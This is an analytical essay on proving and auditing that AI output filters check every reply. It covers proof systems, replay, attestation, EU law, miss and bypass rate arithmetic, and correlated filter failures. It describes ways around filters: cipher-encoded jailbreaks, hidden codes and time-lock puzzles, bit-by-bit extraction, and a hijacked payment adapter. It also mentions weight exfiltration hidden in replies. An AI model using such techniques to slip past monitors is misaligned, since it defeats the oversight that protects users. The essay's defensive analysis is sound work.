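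In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the proving time for models on the scale of LLaMA-2 at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Proving times have been falling. Song cites FlashProve, which proves a 400-billion-parameter model in about 72 times the computing time a normal server needs to read the prompt. But FlashProve, like ZK-DeepSeek, proves the behaviour of a whole-number copy of the model, while the provider serves users from the original. The copy and the original occasionally disagree when a choice is close, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. For an output filter, the provider can simply deploy the whole-number copy as the real filter and measure its accuracy.

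### Proving a random sample of the steps

*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, avoids the copy. The provider commits to the model, its number formats, its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing words, then serves users as usual while recording intermediate results. After each reply, the provider commits to the record. A random draw then selects some of the steps, and the provider proves that each one is correct to within the rounding error of the hardware.

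In the stricter setting, the draw takes 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover reading the prompt, computing the reply and choosing its tokens. If half of a pool is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10³¹. The draw needs this many samples because a dishonest provider could otherwise keep retrying until a draw missed the errors.

Song used a setting with 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 600 million parameters. The proof took 450 seconds on one graphics processor, or 570 with preparation, which is about 103 times the 5.5 seconds the model took to write the reply. Checking the proof took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. In a separate test with fewer samples, the checker accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including proofs for replies from a compressed model and for a reply edited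 after the model wrote it. Song also checked a large part of the mathematics in Lean, but some steps remain assumptions.

Version 1 doesn't cover classifiers that run alongside the model. Song notes that a provider could commit to a classifier as a separate model, but the design would work poorly for a filter. It is meant to catch providers who save money, and it accepts a reply even if slightly less than half of the computation in a pool is wrong. A provider who wants to cheat on a filter needs to change only one answer, from "block" to "allow". If tampering with a late step is enough, and that step counts for 1% of its pool, 105 samples will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 35%. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee, so a filter's verdict needs a proof of every step.

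Timing is also a problem. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a correct record of the calculation, but the provider can produce that record after sending the reply. Likewise, a proof about a filter would show that the filter returns "allow" for this text, but not that it did so before release. When the proof takes minutes, users won't wait for it, so it can expose a bypass only after the reply has been sent.

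### Repeating the calculation

An auditor with access to the model can run it again. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the auditor should get the same tokens, apart from a few differences caused by rounding on different machines. Rinberg and colleagues measure how plausible each token is after allowing for those differences, in order to stop an intruder from stealing a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. For a one-terabyte model and a service that sends 1,000 gigabits of traffic a day, they estimate that their check on a 30-billion-parameter model would increase the time needed for the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

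Replaying a reply is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the finished text in parallel. That compares with a factor of about 103 for *FlashProve-Next*. Replay also examines every token instead of a sample, but the auditor needs the weights, the full conversation and the seed. Song correctly objects that ordinary customers of a closed model never have these, but a regulator or a contracted auditor might.

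Some related methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal values. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and compute matching fingerprints, so these methods show only that the text is consistent with the model.

Replay is much simpler for a filter than for a chat model, because a filter normally returns the same result for the same text. The auditor collects released replies, runs the declared filter on them and looks for any that it blocks. Except in borderline cases that rounding could explain, each blocked reply is evidence that the operator skipped the filter, changed it or ignored its result.

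If an auditor reruns the filter on a released reply and the reply passes, that is only weak evidence that the filter ran before release. Suppose the filter would block 1% of a service's replies, but the operator never runs it. Then 99% of the released replies would still pass, and the auditor would need to check about 300 random replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one that the filter would have blocked. If the operator skips the filter on only 1% of traffic, the auditor would need about 30,000. Someone other than the operator has to choose the sample, and it has to come from all released replies.

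However, replay does measure how often users receive text that the declared filter would have stopped. The public probably cares more about this than about coverage itself, since if nobody receives such text, it matters less whether the filter ran each time.

Recipients can run a public filter such as Llama Guard on each reply before reading it, so they don't need an auditor. For the final text alone, a recipient with enough computing power gets stronger evidence this way than by checking somebody else's proof that the filter ran. Attestation is still useful because Jin and colleagues' guardrail can also check tool calls and intermediate steps that the user never sees.

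### The price of proving only the filter

A filter can be much smaller than the model it guards. It also reads a text once and gives a short verdict, while a chat model runs again for every token it writes, so a proof for the filter should take less computation. None of the systems described here has a published proving time for an output filter, so the nearest evidence comes from small language models. The table adds three older systems that Song cites. The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they show only the rough scale.

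| System | Model | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 22 seconds |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3, 600 million parameters | 450 seconds |

For a service that sends 10 million replies a day, proving every verdict at 450 seconds each would keep about 52,000 graphics processors running continuously. At 22 seconds each, it would take about 2,500 machines, for a filter no larger than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Neither is realistic for a homework helper. Proving every verdict is more practical for an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, since five or six processors could keep up even at the slower rate. Each payment would have to wait several minutes, but many payments can wait that long.

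For high-volume services, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies. The provider must commit to every reply before an outsider picks which ones to prove. Otherwise, it could take more care with the chosen ones. Proving 1% would still take about 520 processors at the slower rate in this example. Random selection would also almost certainly miss a bypass that an attacker uses a handful of times.

Proving only the gate would take far less computation, because the gate compares a few short fields and doesn't interpret the text. But the proof wouldn't show that the declared classifier produced the verdict, so the outsider would again have to rely on attestation, replay or trust for that.

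### What the law asks for

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three sets of rules for powerful AI models: the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three decide which models to regulate mainly by the computing power used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. None of the thresholds creates a duty at inference, the stage when a model answers users and an output filter runs.

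The AI Act has other rules that apply after training. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider could name its output filter as one way it reduces risk, but the article doesn't require evidence that the filter checks every output.

Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. This could help considerably in checking coverage if inspectors obtained the code around the model as well as the model, because they could then look for paths that avoid the gate. They would also need evidence that the code they received is the code in service, which attestation would help provide.

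Balan and colleagues suggest that authorities under the AI Act could verify cryptographic proofs directly. They also report that zero-knowledge proofs have no widely adopted standard, and that nobody has yet built a pipeline verifiable from training data to output. A regulator who wanted to require such proofs today would first have to write the technical specification.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at inference, and finds that 15 already rest on technology in commercial use. This rating concerns whether the technology exists, and it assumes that the company cooperates. Ansari's list of threats includes a company that subverts attestation or lies about which model it runs, and Ansari rates none of the 20 methods as adequate against a government that operates the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgements, and a second rater, who scored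 seven of the methods, agreed exactly on five.

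## How do guarantees about the model, the filter and the system combine?

A proof of coverage rules out harmful text reaching users by bypassing the filter. How much this helps users depends on how often the model writes harmful text and how often the filter fails to recognise it. A company can combine these two rates, but the result can be badly wrong if the company assumes they are independent.

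### Adding up the ways out

Let h be the share of the model's replies that are harmful. Let b be the share of those harmful replies that bypass the filter, and let m be the miss rate, the share of checked harmful replies that the filter allows. A harmful reply gets out if it bypasses the filter, or if the filter checks it and misses it. The share of all replies that are both harmful and released is therefore

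h × ( b + (1 − b) × m )

Suppose the model writes one harmful reply in every 1,000, and 1% of replies bypass the filter, whether they are harmful or not. In their test of Proof-of-Guardrail, the attested guardrail for agents, Jin and colleagues found that its safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe examples. The table compares this miss rate with those of better filters and gives the number of harmful releases per million replies.

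| Miss rate | With 1% bypass | With no bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 465 | 460 |
| 10% | 109 | 100 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1 |

For a company with the weakest filter, removing every bypass prevents only 5 of 465 harmful releases, about 1%. Spending the same money on a better classifier would probably do more good. When the filter's miss rate is 0.1%, removing the bypasses cuts harmful releases elevenfold. Bypasses and misses matter about equally when their rates are equal, as in the 1% row.

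The filter's identity affects m, the miss rate. Suppose an update fails on one server in twenty, leaving the old filter in place there. If the old filter misses 20% of harmful replies and the new one misses 0.1%, the average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. Even if every reply passes through a filter, the service releases 11 harmful replies per million, as many as it would if every server ran the new filter but 1% of replies bypassed it.

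A proof of coverage doesn't quite justify setting b to zero, because the proof's model of the system may leave out a route. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance of such an omission, and that it would let 1% of harmful replies bypass the filter, the expected value of b is 0.05%. With the 0.1% filter, that raises the expected number of harmful releases from 1 to 1.5 per million. With a better filter, the same doubt about the proof would raise the expected number by a larger proportion.

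### When harmful replies take the unchecked route

The table assumes that harmful replies bypass the filter as often as harmless ones, but attackers look for the unchecked route. If they find it and send half of all harmful replies that way, the overall bypass rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%, because harmful replies are such a small part of the traffic. But b rises to 50%, so a service with the 0.1% filter releases about 500 harmful replies per million instead of 11. Closing the route reduces that number to 1.

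A measured average gives only weak protection against this. The bound from 100,000 probes that find no bypass still allows up to 30 bypasses per million replies. If all of them carried harmful text, they would release thirty times as much of it as the 0.1% that the filter misses.

Once the route around the filter is closed, attackers can still try to fool the classifier. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past it and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because skilled attackers learn from their failures while less skilled ones may just repeat them. The filter's miss rate on ordinary harmful replies is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will take a determined attacker to get past it.

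The model and the filter can also fail on the same requests without any attacker. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, worded each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt way. Given eight tries at each version, the model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt ones at least once, but 340 of the indirect ones. Several safety classifiers that Karne ran on the same requests were also best at recognising the blunt versions.

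This makes it misleading to multiply the model's failure rate by the filter's. The model answered 71 of the 647 direct versions, or 11%, and a classifier called Qwen3Guard missed 11% of all 647. Qwen3Guard missed 31% of the 71 that the model answered, so about 22 requests got past both. Multiplying the two overall rates would give an estimate of about 8.

Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged and shifted Qwen3Guard's internal values by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the requests that the model answered, up from 26%. Training Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness raised the share it caught from 24% to 89%.

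Karne tested classifiers that read requests, so the figures don't apply directly to output filters. An indirect question can still get a direct answer, which may be easier for an output filter to detect. The lesson about measurement still applies, though. The m in the formula is the miss rate on harmful replies written by this model, so a company should measure it on those replies rather than on harmful texts from elsewhere.

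### What the measured rates look like

The measured accuracy of public filters is well below that in the bottom row of the table. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 also flagged 11% of the safe examples, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports miss rates for older filters on public benchmarks. The original Llama Guard missed 58.2% of harmful responses on average, and between 41.4% and 69.6% on individual benchmarks. Two versions of another filter, Aegis-Guard, missed 20.7% and 39.7%.

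All three of these filters missed a larger share of harmful responses than of harmful prompts. The original Llama Guard missed an average of 40.5% of harmful prompts. A company that quotes a classifier's score on prompts may therefore overstate how well it works as an output filter. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing before they answer, scores filters separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response. The score for the final response is the relevant one for a chat service's output filter, unless the service also shows users the reasoning.

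Newer filters often come with a different kind of score, which the formula can't use directly. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' own filters with four public ones using F1, a combination of recall (the share of harmful texts caught) and precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful). On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, Llama Guard 4 scored 73.9, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 78.5, and the larger of two Qwen3Guard models 80.8. If precision is P and recall is R,

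F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A filter with an F1 of 80% could catch every harmful text but flag many harmless ones, or flag no harmless texts but miss a third of the harmful ones, so a buyer needs to see recall and precision separately. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" and the comparison counts such texts as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better result. A real service has to choose in advance how to treat them.

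False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If a system produces 10 million replies a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies blocks about 100,000 a day. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. On one false-alarm test in *Exstill*, gpt-oss-safeguard and the Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless items, although test developers may choose such items because they look harmful.

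There is little evidence about h either. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) sent 84 test cases to each of ten models and used other models to judge the answers. Only 449 of 1,588 attempted judgements succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for harmful compliance, but the judges had assessed just 30 of its responses, some of them to harmless prompts. Even if all 30 prompts had been harmful, the 3/n rule would only show that the model complies with fewer than about 10% of such prompts. Converting that to a rate per reply would also require data on how often users send harmful prompts.

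For a general harm filter with these miss rates, a 1% bypass rate adds little to the average risk. Verified coverage matters more where attackers might find the bypass, or where the filter has a narrower job. For instance, a filter that blocks exact copies of a company's secret keys can miss almost none of them, so bypasses may cause most of the leaks.

### Several filters at once

Companies often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. *SAGE* gives bounds on how often both will fail, assuming that a harmful reply gets out only if every filter misses it. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful replies. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 0.25% of harmful replies (5% × 5%). If nothing is known about how their misses are related, the only safe bound is 5%, because the second filter might miss exactly the replies that the first one misses.

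Eslamimehr's third bound lies between these. It supposes that some common cause, such as a language that neither filter was trained on, makes both fail together. Let γ be the probability of the common cause, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the filters' miss rates when it is absent. The chance that both miss is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂

With γ = 1% and miss rates of 5%, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%. That is five times the figure for independent filters. A third filter of the same quality lowers the bound only to 1.01%, and adding more filters can't bring it below 1%. To get lower, the company has to make the common cause rarer, for example by choosing filters trained on different data.

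This formula has the same form as the one for bypasses, with b in place of γ. A bypass is a common cause, because a reply that never reaches the gate skips every filter behind it. Adding filters therefore can't make up for missing coverage. A proof of coverage removes this common cause but not the blind spots that the filters share.

If two filters each have a 5% miss rate, a correlation of only 0.21 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from 0.25% to 1.25%. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of classifiers missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. The test used 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single classifier missed 153 of them and the best pair missed 108. But the pair also flagged more harmless requests, 1.8% instead of 1%, and when Karne let the best single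 classifier flag as many, it missed only 116.

Different kinds of filter may share fewer blind spots. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal values. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe and a separate text classifier make more independent errors than two separate text classifiers do. But Karne's probes had much the same weakness as the text classifiers. The benefit seems to vary between combinations, so a company has to measure how often its own two filters miss the same thing.

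*SAGE* handles changed conditions similarly. It estimates risk by combining the measured rate with the worst case, weighted by how far conditions may have shifted since the test. If the measured risk is 0.1% and the company allows for a 1% chance that the measurement no longer applies, it should plan for 99% × 0.1% + 1% × 100%, or about 1.1%. As with the 5% doubt about a proof, the small chance of being wrong adds more to the total than the measured risk does.

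Eslamimehr also used PRISM, a model checker that can calculate probabilities, on two small models of how a company manages its AI system. In the first, which has 9 states, PRISM confirmed that the system never discloses anything to outside parties without authorisation. In the second, which has 8 states, it confirmed that a release goes live only when it meets every prerequisite, that a breach leads directly to containment or a return to an earlier version, and that approval lapses when it expires or the system changes. The last rule is useful for combining guarantees because it stops a company from relying on a miss rate measured before the filter changed.

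Neither model checks that every output reaches the filter. PRISM also calculates a 2% chance of an unsafe reply, but this is just the product of two illustrative numbers, 0.50 and 0.04. Eslamimehr has specified but not deployed the access controls, monitors and rollback services in *SAGE*, so the proofs are about a design.

### Harm that a filter can't recognise

Better training can lower a filter's miss rate, but any filter has theoretical limits on what it can recognise. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) distinguish semantic filtering, which judges what a text means or does, from syntactic filtering, which checks its form, such as whether it contains a listed word. They argue that perfect semantic filtering is impossible.

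The first concerns replies that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every possible program into malware and harmless software. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and that attackers may not be able to find the cases a filter can't decide. A filter can also refuse any program it can't classify, though it will then block some harmless ones.

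The second reason is that forbidden texts can be sent in code, and this argument also applies to short texts. Suppose the model and a user share a code in which "The garden needs rain" stands for a forbidden instruction. A filter that sees only this sentence cannot detect the instruction. The same is true of any permitted sentence, because some reversible code always turns a forbidden text into it. So unless the filter blocks everything, any text it allows might be a forbidden text in code.

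The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter receives only the output. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, which may contain the instructions for the code. Attacks are also harder in practice because attackers usually have to choose a code before they know what the model will write. If they use ordinary encryption, the output is a string of random-looking characters, which a service can refuse to send.

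Glukhov and colleagues also describe *mosaic prompts*, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. One of their examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A function that encrypts files has many legitimate uses, so there is little reason to block it when a filter checks only that function. The attack works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together, which is the hard part of some harmful projects.

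In the worst case, a user can extract a forbidden text even if the output filter permits only two replies. The user asks the model to answer "yes" if the next binary digit of the text is 1 and "no" if it is 0. With eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. A limit on requests would slow this down considerably, and a filter on prompts might detect the strange instructions.

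Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, reach a related result in which the user and the model don't need a secret code. The harmful text is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can open by doing a long calculation that more computers can't speed up. In a small example, squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can take a shortcut by dividing 2¹⁰ by 6 × 10, keeping the remainder 4, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use far more squarings and replace 77 with a number too large for anyone else to factor.

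Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to construct harmful prompts that any filter running much faster than the model can't distinguish from harmless ones. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follows the harmful instruction inside. In their construction for output filters, the model writes a reply that contains a puzzle, and the harm appears only when somebody later solves it. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't recognise such a reply if solving the puzzle takes much longer than the filter runs.

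Both results assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and both concern a model that Ball and colleagues designed to look for puzzles or to produce them. The results prove that no efficient filter can work for every possible model and kind of harm, which is a much weaker claim than that filters fail for the models in use today. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text.

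In an experiment inspired by the theory, Ball and colleagues tested two filters on 1,097 jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the original prompts and 88% after the researchers encoded them with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet. For ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, the share rose from 79% to 92%. A Caesar cipher is far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, so these filters fell well short of any theoretical limit.

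For an attacker who has found a working code, m is close to 1. The formula then gives h whatever b is, so verified coverage doesn't help against that attacker.

Even in the worst case, a service can restrict the model to a list of approved replies, as with response templates, although each choice between two replies still reveals one bit of information. Glukhov and colleagues also suggest access control, which keeps outputs influenced by untrusted people away from sensitive tools and data without judging what the outputs mean. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model and access to the model's internals. Probes have that access but are usually far smaller than the model.

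### Contracts between components

The formula treats the system as a single gate with filters behind it. But a tool call may pass through a policy check, a format converter and a payment service, perhaps from three different suppliers. Each can work correctly by its own standards while the whole system does something that nobody approved.

In an example from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a policy check approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". An adapter, the program that prepares the payment for the bank, has to replace this name with an account number, but attackers have taken over the adapter and it inserts their own account. The adapter's digital signature is still valid, because the adapter produced the message. A list of permitted tools doesn't help, because the action is still a payment. A single-use pass doesn't help either if the system issues it after the adapter has finished,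 because the pass then matches the attackers' account.

Nothing so far checks whether the account number belongs to merchant 9. Zheng and Yang add a trusted directory that signs a statement linking the name to the account, for this task and a limited time. Before the payment goes out, a separate verifier compares the approved name and the final account number with the directory's statement. The adapter can't forge the directory's signature, so the verifier rejects the payment.

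This is an application of *assume-guarantee contracts*, an established way of reasoning about systems with many parts. Each component's contract lists what it needs from earlier components, what it ensures if it gets that, what it must preserve, and what it may change under a stated rule. The components fit together if everything that one needs is ensured by an earlier one and preserved in between. For the chat service, the contracts might be:

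| Component | Needs | Ensures | Must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | a draft reply | final text in the user's language | the recipient |
| Filter | final text | "allow" applies to this text, recipient and policy version | text and recipient |
| Sender | a current "allow" for exactly this text and recipient | the recipient receives the text | text and recipient |

If someone puts the translator after the filter, the filter no longer receives the final text, and the sender has no verdict for the text it is about to send. An engineer can find this mistake by comparing the contracts, without testing any replies.

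A contract can also state the conditions under which a measured miss rate applies. For example, the filter's entry might specify that it misses at most 1% of harmful replies when the text is in one of the 20 languages in its test. If the company launches the service in a new language, the contract shows that the 1% rate does not cover that language, so the company has to test the filter again or block replies in that language. This keeps the measured guarantee separate from the proved one while showing that the service relies on both.

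Zheng and Yang, the founders of ZAST.AI, built a prototype called Continuity and tested it with 32 kinds of fault, including losing the record of where a value came from, using an expired permission and reaching a tool by an unmonitored path. They made 20 variations of each fault in each of four settings, such as payments and email, for a total of 2,560 attacks. With all its checks on, Continuity allowed no harmful effects, completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. Harmful effects occurred in 65.6% of attacks on the strongest incomplete version, which had a policy check and single-use passes but didn't verify what happened between them.

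The gap between 0% and 65.6% depends heavily on the choice of tests. Zheng and Yang chose the faults, built the defences against them and designed the incomplete versions for comparison. The 20 variations mostly change names and amounts, so the suite contains at most 128 distinct cases. The tests also didn't involve a language model. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply, and Zheng and Yang say the result doesn't estimate real attack rates. It does show that good checks on individual components can leave large gaps between those components.

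Zheng and Yang prove that every protected effect has a complete chain of approvals if seven conditions hold. The last condition is complete mediation. If an agent can reach a tool by any path that skips the final check, the guarantee fails for that kind of effect, however well the other checks work. When they disabled mediation in the prototype, 24 of the 128 cases succeeded again. The proof also covers only an abstract design, and nobody has verified the 1,523 lines of Python at the prototype's core.

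Continuity doesn't guarantee that approved information is true. If the trusted directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, the system will send the money to that account. Continuity also doesn't stop an agent from writing harmful text to its user.

### Proofs about software and safety in the world

Some AI safety researchers hope that formal verification will go much further and prove, for example, that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful or that a drone can't hurt anyone. Critics reply that a proof applies to a system of symbols with exact rules, and that nobody has such rules for human bodies or societies. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a person over many years, but in 2022, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what researchers could do. Proving that a chatbot's reply will never mislead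 anyone would require knowing who will read it, where they will repost it and what they already believe.

Even with exact rules, the proof would need detailed data about the people and places involved, and for most serious threats that data doesn't exist. Advanced AI could help find proofs, but it has done much less to supply the missing models of the world. The critics also point out that someone using an AI service over the internet can't tell whether a proof describes the system answering them.

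The critics' best example is a Mars landing. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the Perseverance lander's software. The proof did not cover the weather on Mars or a broken transistor. By one estimate, programming faults account for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so eliminating them all would leave about 80%. The remaining share is even larger in the first row of the table for output filters, where removing every bypass leaves about 99% of the harmful releases.

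This argument is strong against claims to have proved an AI system safe, but much weaker against narrower claims, including some of the proposals it targets. Proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a synthesiser refuses a fixed list of sequences, doesn't require a simulation of the human body. Coverage is also a narrow claim. To prove it, engineers need an accurate model of the program around the AI model, and they can read, test and simplify that program. The Mars example supports such work, because the engineers there did get a useful guarantee about their software.

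Two of the criticisms still apply to coverage. The processor may not behave as the proof assumes, and a user may be using a different system from the one the engineers verified. Attestation addresses the second problem, but physical access to the hardware can weaken it.

The argument also limits what a company can conclude from proving that every reply went through the filter. The company can measure how often the filter disagrees with human judges about which replies are harmful, but the judges' labels are only predictions of what readers will do.
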